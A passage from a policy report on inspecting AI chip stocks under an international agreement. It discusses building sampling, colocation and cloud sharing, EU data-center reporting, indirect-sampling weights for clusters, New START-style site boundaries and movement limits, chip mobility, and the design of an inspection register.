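Inspectors can sample campuses, then buildings within them, then halls within those buildings, because each smaller unit fits inside a larger one. They can't do the same with building 1, A and the cluster. Building 1 contains only part of A's stock, A owns only part of what is in building 1, and the cluster includes some of both.

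Inspectors can still count chips without confusion, because each chip is in one building and has one owner. The total is 18,000 whether they add up the rows or the columns. But if they have visited only building 1, they will have difficulty working out how large the cluster is, or how many companies own more than 5,000 chips.

### Cages, rented machines and virtual machines

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of shared data center. In a colocation data center, customers install and manage their own servers. In a "co-hosting" data center, the operator also supplies the servers, and customers run their own software on them. Inspectors would need to divide co-hosting data centers further, because some customers rent whole machines and others rent virtual ones.

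A colocation tenant often keeps its machines in a cage, a fenced and locked area inside a hall. If the tenant opens the cage, inspectors can read every serial number and compare it with the tenant's inventory. From outside, they can count the racks but not the chips in them.

When a customer rents whole machines from a cloud provider, the provider owns the chips and has their serial numbers. If a customer rents 500 servers with eight chips each, inspectors can count 4,000 chips. Nothing on the machines shows who is renting them, so inspectors need the provider's rental records, which they can compare with the customer's declaration.

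A virtual machine is software that behaves like a separate computer. A provider can run several on one server, and can split one Nvidia H100 chip into as many as seven parts for different customers. Providers can also move a virtual machine to other hardware, as Google does during maintenance.

| Kind of sharing | Usual chip owner | What inspectors can count on site | Where they learn who uses the chips |
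|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation cage | Tenant | Every chip in the cages that tenants open | The tenant |
| Whole rented machines | Cloud provider | Every chip | The provider's rental records |
| Virtual machines | Cloud provider | Every chip | The provider's software logs, for a stated time |

### Why a count by customer fails

Suppose a provider has 1,000 H100s in one building. It rents out 700 whole, splits each of another 200 into seven parts, and leaves 100 idle. Inspectors would read 1,000 serial numbers, and those numbers would stay the same even if the provider reassigned every customer during the inspection.

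The customers' declarations could give several other totals, even if every customer is honest. If customers count each part as one GPU, they will declare 2,100 in all. If they count each part as a seventh of a GPU, they will declare 900. And if all 700 whole chips pass from one customer to another at noon, both customers might declare them for that day, which would add 700 to either total.

An agreement could ask for chip-hours instead. The 1,000 chips provide 24,000 chip-hours a day. Customers would account for 21,600 of these, and the provider would report the other 2,400 as idle. These figures should add up, but inspectors can't check the split by looking at the racks, so they would have to rely on the provider's logs and bills.

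Another option is to count at a fixed moment. The European Commission does this for one of its measures, which covers the servers in place on 31 December. A fixed date works for equipment that takes weeks to install, but a customer renting virtual machines could stop its job an hour before the count and restart it afterward. A past moment chosen at random would be harder to prepare for, if the logs go back far enough.

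Virtual machines therefore make no difference to an agreement that limits how many chips a company may own, but they matter a great deal if the agreement limits how much computing a developer may use or, as Baker and colleagues propose, requires users as well as owners to file declarations.

### Who reports for a shared data center in the European Union

The EU already requires operators to report on shared data centers, in order to track energy and water use. The requirement applies if the installed servers, storage and network equipment have a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts (kW), enough for 400 to 500 H100s by the rough figures used earlier. The Irish government's guidance, *Data Centre Energy and Sustainability Performance Reporting Obligations*, reduces the test to whether a company operates a data center in Ireland that reaches 500 kW.

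The threshold applies to the data center as a whole. If ten colocation tenants use 100 kW each, the operator has to report 1,000 kW and the tenants report nothing to the EU. Even a tenant using 50 MW across several colocation buildings has no reporting duty. One clear advantage for a sampling frame is that a shared building should appear only once, whereas it could appear several times if both owners and users had to file.

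It is less clear what an entry covers. The European Commission treats a data center as one structure or a group of structures. (The EU's NIS 2 cybersecurity directive has similar wording, which the European Union Agency for Railways' *Data centre service* reproduces.) Data centers in different locations need separate reports, and so does each data center on a campus. But an operator with eight neighboring buildings could call them one data center with eight structures, or a campus of eight data centers. Operators do have to state whether they are reporting on a single structure or a group, so inspectors would know which entries they might need to split.

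Some users would also be hidden. Suppose a cloud company rents a hall in a colocation building and rents out machines there to its own customers. It doesn't manage the building's power and cooling, so it appears to be a colocation customer under the regulation, and the landlord files the report. The cloud company's customers would then be two steps away from the landlord.

The report would give inspectors little help with counting. It includes the municipality, the names and contact details of the owner and operator, floor areas, and energy and water use, but no street address, list of tenants or number of chips. The nearest thing to a chip count is a performance score for servers, and operators need to include only servers installed since the regulation took effect. Colocation operators may extrapolate that score from data covering at least 90 percent of the new servers' power demand.

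DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a technology trade association, objected even to this much disclosure because colocation customers would have to give confidential and possibly competitive data to another business, the colocation operator. The Commission's final rules let operators collect data from their customers anonymously. For the first two reporting periods, operators that couldn't gather enough server data could instead estimate how much of the floor area their figures covered. The European Commission's March 2026 draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), would make that allowance permanent.

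The Commission and national governments must keep each data center's report confidential, and the public sees only totals and averages. This may soon change under the final amendment that the Commission published on 21 September 2026. According to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council have two months to scrutinize it. If it takes effect, the EU will issue a public energy and water label for each reporting data center by 15 August 2027. In the draft annexes, the label includes the data center's name, type, operator and location (European Commission, 2026). Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026) reports that the main later change added figures on nuclear energy, so the label probably still includes those items.

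The labels would amount to a public list of Europe's larger data centers, which inspectors could use to look for sites missing from chip declarations. The list would omit data centers that exclusively support a member state's defense or civil protection, which the draft exempts, and it would not separate AI data centers from the rest.

Finland has proposed a register that would suit inspectors better. According to Legal 500's *Data Centre Register Proposal* (2026), companies would have to register data centers of 0.5 megawatts or more before construction starts, and report changes in ownership, control or operator within 60 days. The government could share details of individual sites with certain public bodies despite confidentiality rules. The register would start on 1 April 2027. But it too would list data centers and the companies that control them, and Legal 500 doesn't mention any duty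 to list tenants' chips.

### What landlords know about their tenants' chips

A colocation operator sells space, security, power, cooling and network access, so it should know how large each cage is, how much power the cage can draw and who has entered it. Inspectors can use the power supply to calculate the maximum number of chips a cage could run. At the 1.2 kW per H100 implied by Scher and Thiergart's estimate, a cage with a 600 kW supply can run about 500 H100s. A tenant that declares 5,000 there must be wrong, but a declaration of 200 could be accurate, since the tenant might be using the remaining power for ordinary servers.

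Landlords may not know which chips their tenants have installed. Lawyers writing for the legal news site Mondaq (2026) say that data center operators who hosted tenants' GPUs may have assumed that American export controls were not a serious concern. They advise operators to find out which GPUs they host, who owns and uses them, and for what purpose. Even an operator outside the United States may be liable if restricted GPUs enter its building through a tenant or subtenant. Civil penalties can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. These penalties give landlords a reason to ask, but don't show that they get accurate answers.

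An inspectorate could meet DIGITALEUROPE's objection by having tenants send their serial numbers directly to inspectors. The landlord would file a separate list of cages, with the tenant and power supply for each. Inspectors could then match the two lists without the landlord learning what its tenants own.

### Whose permission inspectors would need

To visit a colocation building, inspectors would need the landlord to let them in and each tenant to open its cage. A tenant that has sublet part of its cage or leased its machines from a bank may also need the subtenant's or the bank's permission. The requirements would depend on the contracts and on national law. If a cloud provider owns every chip in a building, it could give inspectors access to all of them, although testing a machine might interrupt a customer's work.

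Asking each tenant for access at the time of the visit would often fail. If a building has 20 tenants and each independently has a 95 percent chance of consenting, the chance that all 20 consent is only 36 percent. An agreement would work better if it required states to make access a legal duty, so that landlords and tenants could write it into their leases before any inspection.

Some cages might stay locked anyway. The standard survey correction for nonresponse would be to scale up the count, so if 18 of 20 tenants opened their cages, and the cages were otherwise comparable, inspectors would multiply the count by 20/18. This assumes that the two locked cages resemble the others. But a tenant with something to hide has the most reason to refuse, so inspectors should report a locked cage as unverified and investigate it separately.

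### Estimating clusters and tenants from a sample of buildings

Inspectors who sample buildings can estimate how many chips each company owns the same way they estimate the total stock. If they find 300 of Company A's chips in a building that had a one-in-ten chance of selection, they count those 300 as 3,000. They don't need to know where A's other chips are.

Inspectors need a different method to estimate the number of clusters or tenants. A cluster in three buildings can enter the sample through any of them, so inspectors are more likely to find it than a cluster in one building. If they sampled one building in ten and multiplied the number of clusters they found by ten, they would overcount large, spread-out clusters.

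Statisticians call the solution indirect sampling. They draw a sample from a list they have, follow links to the units they care about, and correct for the number of links. Insee, the French statistics office, gives the example of a survey that reaches children through their parents. A child with two parents on the list has two chances of entering the sample, so the survey must give that child a smaller weight than a child with one parent on the list.

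Monroe Sirken of the US National Center for Health Statistics developed an early version in the 1970s, for surveys in which several households could report the same event. An event's "multiplicity" is the number of households that could report it. Sirken later used the same idea to sample businesses through the households that deal with them. Ayhan explains that the estimates are unbiased if people report the multiplicity correctly, but that this is often difficult because they forget or the records don't include it.

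Lavallée (2001), in *Correcting for Non-Response in Indirect Sampling*, describes a more general version called the generalized weight share method. Applied to a cluster of chips, it works as follows:

1. Draw buildings, giving building *j* a known probability *pⱼ*.
2. For each drawn building, identify every cluster that has chips there.
3. For each of those clusters, find *L*, the number of buildings on the sampling frame that contain any of its chips.
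4. Add up 1/*pⱼ* over the drawn buildings that contain part of the cluster, and divide by *L*.

The result is the cluster's weight:

*w = (1/L) × (sum of 1/pⱼ over the drawn buildings linked to the cluster)*

Adding up the weights gives an estimate of the number of clusters. To estimate the total number of chips in clusters of a certain kind, inspectors would multiply each of those clusters' weights by its number of chips and add the results. The same steps work for tenants.

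Suppose every building has a one-in-ten chance of selection and inspectors find three clusters. The first is in a single building and gets a weight of 10. The second spans three buildings, and inspectors selected one of them, so its weight is 10/3. The third spans four buildings, and they selected two, so its weight is 20/4, or 5. Adding the weights gives an estimate of about 18 clusters in all.

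The method can require inspectors to visit more buildings than they draw. Lavallée requires the survey to cover the whole of any cluster it reaches, so inspectors who draw one of a cluster's three buildings must also find out how many chips are in the other two, either by going there or by relying on the declaration. If they draw 16 buildings, each containing part of a different three-building cluster, they might have to visit 48.

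### A cluster in three buildings

The weights average out correctly, even though inspectors will miss most clusters in any one year. Take a single cluster that spans three buildings, and suppose inspectors draw each building independently with probability 0.1. Each drawn building then adds 10/3 to the weight:

| Buildings drawn, out of three | Probability | Weight | Probability × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
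| None | 72.9% | 0 | 0 |
| One | 24.3% | 3.33 | 0.81 |
| Two | 2.7% | 6.67 | 0.18 |
| Three | 0.1% | 10 | 0.01 |

The last column adds up to 1, so on average inspectors count the cluster once. In a single draw, they will record it as zero clusters or as more than three, so the method is useful only when they add up many clusters. With 100 such clusters in separate buildings, the estimate would average 100, with a standard error of about 17.

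This relies on knowing that *L* is three. Suppose the operator reports a different number and inspectors believe it:

| Links reported | Added by each drawn building | Expected count | Expected chips, if the cluster has 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 10/3 | 1 | 9,000 |
| 6 | 10/6 | 0.5 | 4,500 |
| 2 | 10/2 | 1.5 | 13,500 |

The expected count is the true number of links divided by the reported number. The operator halves its cluster's expected count by claiming three extra buildings, without moving a chip or falsifying a serial number. Visiting more buildings won't correct the error, because every visit uses the same wrong *L*.

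Only false links have this effect. If the operator actually connects a few of the cluster's chips in three more listed buildings, *L* really is six, the expected count remains 1, and the chance that inspectors find the cluster rises from 27 percent to 47 percent. *L* must not include buildings outside the sampling frame, since inspectors can't find the cluster by sampling them. If the cluster has three listed buildings and one unlisted one, and inspectors divide by four instead of three, the expected count falls to 0.75.

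### Checking the number of links

Lavallée writes that a survey overestimates the total if it can't identify every link and uses only the ones it finds. He sees no "miracle" solution. Statisticians can model the missing links or adjust the result to match figures from another source, but he concludes that it is best to measure the number of links exactly. He is writing about surveys with missing information, whereas in an inspection an operator might also invent links, so inspectors need evidence that the operator doesn't control.

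Extra links are the easier kind to check, because the operator has to name the buildings. Suppose it names six, but only three hold the cluster's machines, and inspectors are already in one of those three. If they search one of the other five at random, they have a 60 percent chance of exposing a false claim. If they search two, the chance is 90 percent.

Inspectors could look for missing links using the cable declarations described earlier for training clusters. If operators filed these before the draw as a network diagram for each building, a link between two buildings should appear in both diagrams. Inspectors could also compare the diagram for a building selected in the draw with the cables there. In a colocation building, the landlord sells network access and may have its own record of each tenant's connections. These checks are inferred from how the buildings work, and nobody appears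 to have tried them in a chip inspection.

A cable between two sites shows only that they could work together. To learn whether they did, inspectors would need declarations from the tenants or developers who ran the jobs. If a cloud provider reports six buildings for a cluster and the developer who rented it reports three, inspectors can ask them to explain the difference. This check fails if the provider and developer are the same company, or if they agree on a false answer. With virtual machines, the declarations also have to cover the same period, because a job that uses three buildings on Monday may use five by Friday.

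Data centers in the EU currently report the total capacity of their incoming and outgoing network connections, averaged over the year, which could help rule out a large link between sites. If a site reported 12.5 gigabytes (100 gigabits) a second in each direction, it could hardly have had an 800-gigabit link to another site all year. The figure is a weak check on recent changes, because a link installed in December would raise the average by only a twelfth of its capacity. The 2026 amendment would remove the figure. The European Commission explained in its draft that the labels wouldn't use the traffic figures and that some parts of the industry had difficulty reporting them.

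Inspectors could link buildings to clusters through tenants, using leases to link buildings to tenants and tenants' declarations to link tenants to clusters. Medous (2025) finds that this approach, called double indirect sampling, reduces the number of links a survey has to observe but can make the estimate less precise, as it did for the French postal service. This method might suit colocation buildings, where a lease is easier to document than a training job.

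When the number of links remains uncertain, inspectors can report a range. If they have drawn one of a cluster's buildings and can confirm only that the cluster spans three to six listed buildings, the cluster's weight is between 1.67 and 3.33. A 9,000-chip cluster would then add between 15,000 and 30,000 chips to the estimated total for clusters. This uncertainty would not affect the count of physical chips in the drawn building.

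## Boundary rules, hard cases and chips that move

An operator can distort an estimate without moving any chips, either by inventing links between its buildings or by choosing where one site ends and the next begins. The nuclear and chemical treaties both let the inspected party draw site boundaries first.

If companies must declare every site with 5,000 or more chips, a company with 9,000 chips on one site could split it into two sites of 4,500 by putting half the halls in a subsidiary's name and building a fence down the middle. It would declare neither site, so inspectors could never select either one for inspection.

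A company that is missing chips may prefer to declare several sites as one, because this makes the shortfall harder to detect. If 500 of a site's 5,000 declared chips are missing and inspectors look for 100 serial numbers chosen at random, they are almost certain to detect that at least one chip is missing. If the company combines that site with others into a single entry of 100,000 chips, with the same 500 missing, inspectors making 100 checks have only a 39 percent chance of detecting the shortfall. They would need about 2,100 checks to be as sure as they were at the smaller site.

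A narrow boundary also makes it easier for an operator to refill an empty building with chips from next door before inspectors count them. An agreement can make such evasion harder by fixing the boundaries and the stock of chips before inspectors announce a visit, as the United States and Russia did for nuclear missiles.

### New START's site diagrams

The New START treaty limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, with 1,550 warheads. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), it entered into force in February 2011, and in 2021 the two countries extended it by five years, to February 2026.

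The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* required each country to give the other a scale drawing of each inspection site. The drawing showed the site's boundary, its road and rail entrances, and every structure, including underground ones, intended for the weapons declared there. The boundary had to enclose all those structures and, where possible, follow visible features such as roads and fences.

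A country could extend a boundary by notifying the other side and sending a new drawing within 72 hours. It could shrink one just as easily if it had demolished the structures it was leaving out. If they were still standing, it had to explain how it would alter them so that the weapons no longer fit inside or through the doors. The two countries then had to agree on the new boundary and on how to inspect the area being excluded.

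Under a similar rule for data centers, an operator could add a building by giving notice, but it could not drop one that still had space and power for racks until inspectors had looked inside. Removing the building's heavy power supply would be equivalent to narrowing the doors.

New START's easy rule for extending a site would be riskier for chips, because an operator could use it to merge a site with a shortfall into a larger one. Inspectors could require their consent for mergers as well. They could also keep a separate count for each building, so that an operator would gain little by merging sites.

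### Limits on movement after notice

New START inspectors named the site they wanted to see only after arriving in the country. Within an hour, the host had to stop missiles, mobile launchers and bombers from leaving the base. The ban also covered any container or closed vehicle large enough to hold one. Once inspectors chose which launchers or bombers to inspect, the ban applied only to those, and it ended when inspectors reached them. Emergency work was exempt.

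The treaty also set deadlines for reporting changes between inspections. The last two in the table come from the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which American officials prepared for the Senate:

| Event | Time limit |
|---|---|
| A country gives notice of a new facility | Site diagram within 72 hours |
| Inspectors reach their point of entry | They name the site within four hours |
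| Inspectors name a base | Movement limits begin within one hour |
| A missile leaves its launcher, for example for maintenance | Notice within five days |
| A solid-fueled missile is due to leave its factory | Notice 48 hours in advance |

Five days would be too long for chips. Each side could use satellites to follow missile movements, but a satellite can't distinguish a truck full of chips from any other truck. The treaty's rule that new missiles began to count when they left the factory is more useful. If chips were counted the same way, they would be on some company's account even on the road or in a crate.

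Chip inspectors would have to change New START's rules in two ways. The treaty stopped missiles from leaving a site, presumably because a country with too many would want to hide the extra ones. Inspectors looking for missing chips would also have to stop replacements from arriving. The second change is that they would have to open crates. New START counted a closed missile canister as full, which could only raise a country's total, but counting empty crates as full would help an operator hide missing chips.

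The other change is needed because AI chips fit in almost any van or equipment cart. A ban modeled on New START would therefore stop nearly all deliveries to the campus, which is tolerable for a few hours but not for the eight days that a full count of Abilene would take. Inspectors could stop movement across the whole campus until they had drawn their sample of buildings, then control only the doors of those buildings. Scher and Thiergart propose security cameras to ensure declared chips stay in their data centers, and these could also record what went through the doors before the inspectors arrived.

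### How quickly operators can move chips

Recent AI hardware is heavy and needs plumbing. The computer maker Lenovo sells Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, and gives weights for many of its parts in a product guide updated in May 2026:

| Part | Number in a rack | Weight of each (kg) | Total (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rack | 1 | 185 | 185 |
| Compute tray with four GPUs | 18 | 29 | 522 |
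| Tray of switches linking the GPUs | 9 | 17 | 153 |
| Management switch | 2 | 11.4 | 23 |

These parts add up to 883 kilograms, excluding the power equipment, coolant pipes and main cabling. RDP's *GB300 NVL72 Anatomy of a 120 kW Rack Scale AI Factory*, a vendor's page, lists the whole rack at 1.36 tonnes. Ten racks with 720 chips would weigh nearly 14 tonnes, which a single large truck could carry.

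Hoses connect each rack to a unit that circulates coolant. Lenovo ships the rack without water, and its equipment list for servicing one includes a lift, a pump, tanks for new and used coolant, and a spill kit. RDP allows 16 weeks for an installation. The first six are for checking the floor and preparing the power supply and pipes, which would be unnecessary in a hall that already has suitable power and pipes. Anchoring the cabinet, filling it with coolant and testing for leaks take another three weeks, and the rest are for the network and software. This is a vendor's plan for a new installation, and crews that install hundreds of racks presumably work much faster.

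But an operator trying to deceive inspectors can remove compute trays, which two people can carry, instead of moving whole racks. Suppose 20 pairs of technicians each remove a tray every ten minutes. In the hour before New START's limits would take effect, they could remove 120 trays, or 480 chips. In a full day they could remove 11,520 chips, more than the 7,500 in a building from the invented population. When a team was inspecting more than one site on the same trip, New START gave the host up to 24 hours to take the team to a site, so without the one-hour rule there would have been plenty of time to remove the chips. The ten minutes is an assumption, and the operator would also need time to drive the trays to the other building and install them.

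Inspectors can make the deception harder by asking technicians to run a test on the chips. If inspectors only read labels, technicians can push borrowed trays into a rack and leave them unconnected. To run a test, a tray needs power, coolant and a network connection. Quick-release fittings may make trays fast to connect where the rack's coolant system is already running, but the work would take much longer in a hall with no racks.

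Liquid cooling also limits where stolen or borrowed chips can go. A GB300 rack uses about 135 kilowatts, and liquid carries away about 90 percent of the heat, so an ordinary server room could not run it. Older air-cooled servers have no coolant lines to drain or test, so staff can unplug the power and network cables, slide a server out and install it in any room with enough electricity and cold air. A server with eight H100s needs about 10 kilowatts, based on the earlier figure of 1.2 kilowatts per H100. Inspectors should therefore expect faster moves and more possible hiding places at sites with older hardware.

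The difference may shrink with Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin. Electronic Design's *Taking the Data Center to the Next Level* describes a Vera Rubin tray that replaces many of the separate electrical and cooling connections with standard ones. This simplifies assembly and would probably make trays quicker to move.

An operator could replace missing chips with spares kept on site, without trucking any in. Lenovo recommends keeping at least 2 percent extra trays on site. At that rate, an Abilene building with 700 racks would have 252 spare trays, or 1,008 chips. If the declaration covered only installed chips, the operator could use the spares to conceal a shortfall of up to about 1,000. The stock that inspectors check therefore has to include the spares in storerooms.

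### Keeping the list current

Even honest companies open, buy and sell data centers, so a list of them goes out of date. National statistical offices have the same problem with businesses in general. They keep business registers and draw their survey samples from them. A typical register has one record for each enterprise (the business as an organization) and one for each of its local units, such as a factory or office at a particular address. Each record has its own number, and a link shows which enterprise a local unit belongs to.

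When an enterprise opens a factory, the statistical office adds a local unit to its list and links it to the enterprise. If the enterprise sells the factory as a working business, the office usually keeps the local unit's number and links the unit to the buyer. In a merger, one enterprise number may disappear while the factories stay on the list. Countries differ on how much a business must change before it counts as a new one.

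For chips, this means giving the permanent number to the campus instead of the company. A sale would then change the operator's name in the entry but keep the campus on the list, so the buyer and seller could not each leave it to the other to declare. A campus that closes should also stay on the list, with a stock of zero chips. New START similarly kept the old site diagrams for facilities that a country had formerly declared.

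Epoch AI already keeps part of its database this way. It records the number of chips by type, owner and date, and treats that number as constant until the next record for the same type. Inspectors could use such a history to see what an operator had declared before a sale or a visit. Epoch also marks whether each number comes from a company or is an estimate, a distinction worth keeping in an inspection register. But its records have no field for the facility's operator or for network links to other sites.

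### A sample register entry

An entry for an invented campus could look like this:

| Field | Entry on 1 March | What inspectors can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Campus | No. 17, with a map of its boundary and entrances | Satellite images and land records |
| Operator | Company A | Contracts with the landlord and customers |
| Chip owner | Company A | Suppliers' invoices |
| Buildings | Buildings 1, 2 and 3, and one storeroom | The map and a walk around the site |
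| Chip count | 7,200 in building 1, 7,200 in building 2, none in building 3, 288 spares in the storeroom | A list of serial numbers for each building and the storeroom |
| Network links | 800 Gbit/s to campus 22, also run by Company A | The entry for campus 22 and the fiber company's lease |

The total is 14,688 chips. The list includes Building 3, which has no chips, because inspectors could not otherwise select it for the sample. An agreement that limits training would also need a field for the companies using the chips.

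With entries like this, inspectors could combine the useful parts of several units:

1. Operators declare all their campuses, and the inspectorate closes the register on a fixed date. Later changes to a boundary apply only to the next draw.
2. Inspectors cover every large operator and draw from its campuses, giving those with more buildings a higher chance. They include the very largest campuses every time.
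3. They name a campus after arriving in the country. Within an hour, the operator stops chips from entering or leaving, and inspectors take the serial-number lists as they stood before the announcement.
4. They draw buildings at random, check the chips in them and test whether some of them work. They also check the storeroom.
5. They compare each network link with the entry for the campus at the other end, and ask both campuses for records of the jobs that used it.

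This design takes its lists of buildings from nuclear safeguards, its movement limits from New START and its two-stage draw from ordinary survey practice. It is not a published proposal.

Suppose Company A has 200 buildings, and inspectors draw ten of its campuses and two buildings on each. Campus 17 then has the same chances of selection as Omaha in the earlier example, 15 percent for the campus and 10 percent for each building. Inspectors therefore multiply each building's count by ten. They check the storeroom whenever they draw the campus, so the storeroom's chance is also 15 percent and they divide its count by 0.15. If they drew buildings 1 and 3 and found everything in order, they would add 72,000 chips for building 1, none for building 3 and 1,920 spares for the storeroom to their estimate of Company A's total.

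### Five hard cases

If a public road runs through a campus, both sides should be one entry, as long as the same company operates them and only the road separates them. Otherwise, an operator could use the road to split a site and fall below a threshold, and a rack that crossed the street would count as moving between two units. Under New START, each part of such a site had its own boundary, and the connecting roads were excluded. Inspectors therefore had no right to check a vehicle on those roads until it reached one of the parts. Under the same rule, an operator could leave a truck full of chips on the road during a count, so a chip agreement should make operators declare anything in transit when the movement limits begin. A campus that crosses a line between two American states should also be one entry, though inspectors may need permits from both states. Recording the state for each building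 would let inspectors make a separate estimate for each state. A campus that crosses a national border should be two entries, because each country is responsible for its own side.

Two operators inside one fence should have separate entries if each has its own buildings, as at New Albany, because neither can open the other's doors. Chips could still pass between the two without going through the outer gate, so inspectors would have to stop movement inside the whole fence whenever they selected either operator. If each had a 10 percent chance of a visit in any year, both would face this disruption in about 19 percent of years. Inspectors visiting one operator would also have no right to search the other's halls for undeclared chips.

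Cages in a colocation hall need a different rule, because listing each one separately would give a building with 20 tenants 20 entries at one address. The building should be a single entry, with its cages listed inside it. Inspectors would draw the building first and then draw cages within it. This saves travel and keeps a tenant on the list when it moves to another cage. However, before drawing any cages, the inspectorate has to match the landlord's list of cages with the tenants' filings and secure a right to enter every cage. It also has to add up each tenant's chips across all the buildings where the tenant rents space.

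If a company's total chip count exceeds the threshold, its small sites should all be on the register. For a company with 40 sites of 300 H100s each, a threshold of 5,000 per site would exempt all 12,000 chips, even if the sites trained one model together. Visiting these sites would be expensive, because each trip would cover only 300 chips, compared with 7,200 in a building on the sample campus. Inspectors could group neighboring sites before the draw and visit a whole group on one trip, but they should choose the groups themselves. The register would also need a minimum site size, so that a single server in an office didn't require an entry. With the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s, the company would have to spread its chips over 750 addresses to keep all of them off the register.

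Two linked campuses should remain two entries, however fast the connection. If inspectors treated them as one unit, they would need two teams for every visit, and the list would change whenever an operator upgraded a link. But if a cluster spans both campuses, inspectors who draw only one will count only part of it. They may need to send a second team to the other campus and allow for the link when they estimate the number of clusters. If the agreement limits training, the operator could avoid some of this work by accepting a cap on the link's speed. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting chips communicate quickly within groups of, for example, 128, but send too little data outside the group for efficient joint training. The cap would have to be very low, since OpenDiLoCo trained across sites with less than 1 Gbit/s. It would also prevent the operator from using the link for other work that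 needs a fast connection.
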